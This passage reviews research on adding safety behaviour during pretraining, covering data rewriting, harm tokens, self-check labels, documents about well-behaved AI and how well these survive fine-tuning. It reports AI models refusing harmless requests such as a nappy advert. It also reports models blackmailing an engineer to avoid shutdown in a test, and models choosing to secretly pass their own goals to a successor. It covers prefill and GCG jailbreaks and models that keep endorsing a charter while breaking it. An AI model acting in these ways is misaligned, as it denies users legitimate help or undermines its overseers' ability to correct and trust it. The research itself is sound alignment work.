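Repair methods such as SafeLoRA protect safety behaviour that developers added at the end of training. Developers can also try to add it earlier, by changing the pretraining corpus but not the loss.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages that open with a request for a way to embezzle money, of which 90 continue with a method and 10 with a refusal. A model that matches this corpus refuses such requests 10% of the time. If developers add 300 dialogues in which the assistant refuses the same kind of request, the share of refusals rises to 310 out of 400, or about 78%. A filter meant to delete the 90 harmful passages is likely to remove many of the refusals too, leaving the model to generalise from harmless requests, which people usually answer.

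Chatbot transcripts that end up in the corpus by accident already shift these proportions. Several research groups have now shifted them on purpose.

### Rewriting harmful web text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on a corpus they had changed in four steps:

1. They scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. A small classifier and a language model each scored every text, and the researchers used the higher score so that little harmful text would slip through.
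2. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote passages with scores of 1 to 3 in an educational frame, using formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were.
3. Passages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, gives a reason and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles about the ethics involved, which they call moral education.
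4. They inserted a special token at random places in harmful text, at a rate of 5% of its length, so that the model would learn to associate the token with harm.

The fourth step makes possible a new way of generating text, called SafeBeam. The program generates several candidate continuations, discards the half most likely to produce the harm token next, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

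Scoring text for harm is difficult. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 8B as a scorer, and it gave a harm score of 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses that jokingly described the sun as a ball of radiation. Its stated reasons were self-harm and radiation exposure.

Straight after pretraining, the model trained on the changed corpus completed 11% of a set of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for a model trained on the raw corpus. Ordinary safety fine-tuning then brought both rates close to zero, but the difference came back when the researchers fine-tuned both models on GSM8K's maths problems. The rate of harmful responses was then 38.8% for the raw-corpus model and 8.4% for the other.

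They used this last test to measure what each step contributed.

| Pretraining data | Harmful responses after maths fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0 plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus harm tokens | About 8% |

Training only on safe text gave a worse result than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. For the rows below, they added text in which somebody recognises the harm and explains or declines, which the safe text mostly lacked. The harm token also had to be present from the start. When the researchers introduced it only during instruction tuning, the rate after maths fine-tuning was about 30%.

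### When to add the safety data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same data and model size but varied when they introduced the full safety mixture. One model trained on the mixture from the start. Two others began on safe text alone and switched to the mixture after 20% or 60% of their 600 billion tokens, and a fourth trained on safe text alone throughout.

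With ordinary sampling, starting after 20 to 60% of pretraining produced the safest base and instruction-tuned models. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at 20% worked best.

SafeBeam changed the best time to introduce safety data. On these tests, it worked best when the data was included from the start of pretraining, probably because the model then had longer to learn what the harm token means. Probes of the final layer also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in that model. But on a harder test, in which an algorithm called GCG searches for a string of text that makes the model comply with a harmful request, SafeBeam did much better when the safety data was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining.

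A later start also means less safety data, since the mixture covers 480 billion tokens if it begins at 20% and 240 billion if it begins at 60%. This difference in data can't explain why starting at 20% sometimes beat starting immediately, because the model that started at 20% was trained on less of the mixture. Sam and colleagues suggest that safety training has a longer-lasting effect once a model has a general grasp of language, but they didn't test this.

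### Teaching a model to check its own text

A model can also infer harmful information from harmless text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data* with an artificial world of invented drugs. Stating that a particular drug leads to heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects. The reverse statement, which starts from heart failure and names a drug that will cause it, counts as harmful.

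The researchers removed every harmful reverse statement from the pretraining text and then taught the model to refuse harmful questions. When an attacker supplied the start of the reply, the model still gave the right drug for 31% of these questions. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome nearly stopped this, but it also cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

An alternative is to insert safety labels into the pretraining text. After each segment of up to about 100 words, a small classifier adds a label that marks the segment as safe or identifies the kind of harm it contains. The text ends after an unsafe label. The model learns to predict the labels like any other tokens, and so learns to stop when its own writing becomes harmful.

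This method lowered the rate of harmful completions from 9.89% to 2.92% in a base model with 1.7 billion parameters, pretrained on 100 billion tokens. A variant that adds a short hint about the next segment after each verdict lowered the rate to 1.01%. These rates aren't comparable with those of Maini and colleagues, whose standard model scored 44% on the same prompts.

The benefit depended on matching post-training. In one attack, the researchers supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let the model continue.

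| Where the model learned to write verdicts | Harmful continuations |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 64% |
| Pretraining only | 65% |
| SFT only | 18% |
| Pretraining and SFT | 7% |

Pretraining on verdicts therefore did nothing against this attack by itself, but it made the later training considerably more effective.

### Does safety pretraining cause over-refusal?

Li and colleagues also criticise SafeLM for refusing harmless requests. It refused to write an advertisement for nappies, and it declined to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate. On a set of ordinary requests, its replies were helpful 89% of the time, compared with 94% for a standard model and 96% for the model trained with verdicts. On IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, it scored 13%, less than half the score of either of the other two models.

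The examples reflect badly on SafeLM, but the comparison doesn't show that its pretraining data caused them. SafeLM had different post-training from the other two models, and over-refusal often comes from that stage. Sam and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training. The models trained on the safety data earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests under ordinary sampling, but refused them slightly more often with SafeBeam. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. The pretraining data may still contribute, but the controlled evidence so far points more towards SafeLM's post-training or SafeBeam.

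### Stories about AI systems

A pretraining corpus also contains a lot of writing about AI systems, much of it about deception and takeover. If a base model predicts an assistant's behaviour partly from this writing, warnings about dangerous AI could make the behaviour they describe more likely.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on an ordinary corpus, and another on a corpus with most of the text about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other.

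The researchers then described situations to "an AI assistant" and offered it two actions. In one situation, the assistant has to design its successor and can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly give it the assistant's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

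| Pretraining text | First set | Second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, as Maini and colleagues also found. The good examples still helped after SFT and DPO. When a system prompt told the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the first set, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on the ordinary corpus.

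Unexpectedly, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI did better after post-training than the one pretrained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that including more examples of a bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

Developers may be able to get most of the benefit without repeating all of pretraining. Post-trained models chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time when researchers included the good documents throughout pretraining, and 15.2% of the time when they added them only in the last 1%. Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment. Choosing between two written options also measures what the model predicts an AI would do, which may differ from what the model does when it can use tools.

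### Documents about the intended assistant

Developers can also train a model on documents that describe the particular assistant they want. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Claude between pretraining and chat training. The work began with a fictional test in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training had covered conversations but hardly any tool use, and that, as a result, the model behaved in the test as its pretraining data suggested an AI in a dramatic story would. In a related test about sabotage, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

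They therefore trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out Claude's intended values and character, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were specifically about blackmail. The persona selection model would predict this, since the stories change what kind of character the language model expects an AI to be. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through RL.

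Training on the same content as chat instead of documents taught the model fewer facts about the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because models get most of their knowledge from documents, while chat data mainly teaches them how to use that knowledge. But the document-trained models still gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they hadn't fully identified with Claude's character.

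Chat data was still very effective at changing behaviour. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma cut the average rate of misaligned actions from 22% to about 1% across three tests, including the blackmail test. The documents therefore seem to supplement post-training rather than replace it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports weaker effects. The company trained models about the size of its o4-mini on the documents from Tice and colleagues, then gave them reasoning training in maths and programming but no safety training. On the two-option questions, the model trained on good examples still did better than the one trained on bad examples, but by less. In ordinary conversations the two mostly scored about the same, and on tasks with tools neither differed significantly on average from a model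 trained without these documents.

The two companies' results may be compatible. Anthropic's documents described the assistant by name, and later training reinforced the same character. OpenAI's documents described AI systems in general, and nothing afterwards encouraged the model to imitate the well-behaved ones. But the models and most of the tests also differed, and both companies were reporting on their own systems.

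### What survives later training

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this more directly on models of up to 110 billion parameters. In an invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews, either by following a charter that shares the work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a base model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies lead to the same choice. When the two policies later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

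Replacing just 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

Bayes' rule makes this result less surprising. Suppose the documents leave odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the charter. Examples on which the policies agree don't change those odds. Suppose also that when the policies disagree, a profit-seeker picks the cheapest crew 99% of the time and a charter-follower does so 1% of the time. Each conflicting example then shifts the odds towards profit-seeking by a factor of 99. Two such examples are enough to make profit-seeking the more likely policy, and the training data contained 164.

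On this reading, documents should matter most where later training provides no evidence. The researchers also tested this, by fine-tuning models on examples that required only five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model then followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the documents only described the two clauses and gave no examples of an AI following them. This is a serious limitation, because developers want documents to cover the situations they can't demonstrate.

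RL also weakened the effect. In a test with another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after SFT but by only 8 after RL without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, so the exact figures may not carry over to real assistants.

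Safety verdicts have a similar weakness. The model from Li and colleagues resisted harmful fine-tuning only when the developer mixed some of the original training data into the customer's fine-tuning data and started each reply with the marker for a verdict. A developer who releases the model's parameters can't enforce either measure. Without these two measures, the model's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmful examples rose from 7% to 79.5%.

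### Admitting ignorance

None of these studies measured whether a model says so when it doesn't know an ordinary fact. Kutasov and colleagues came closest with a hallucination test, but it was about Claude's constitution.

Abstention is also harder to add to pretraining data than refusal. A classifier can label a manual on embezzlement before training starts, because the manual is harmful whichever model is trained on it. But whether "I don't know" is the right reply to the birthday prompt depends on what a particular model has learned, which a classifier can't determine from the document.

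Developers might get around this problem by pausing pretraining, testing which facts the model can recall, and labelling facts as known or unknown in the remaining training text. They would have to repeat the test because the model may know a fact at 60% of pretraining that it didn't know at 20%.
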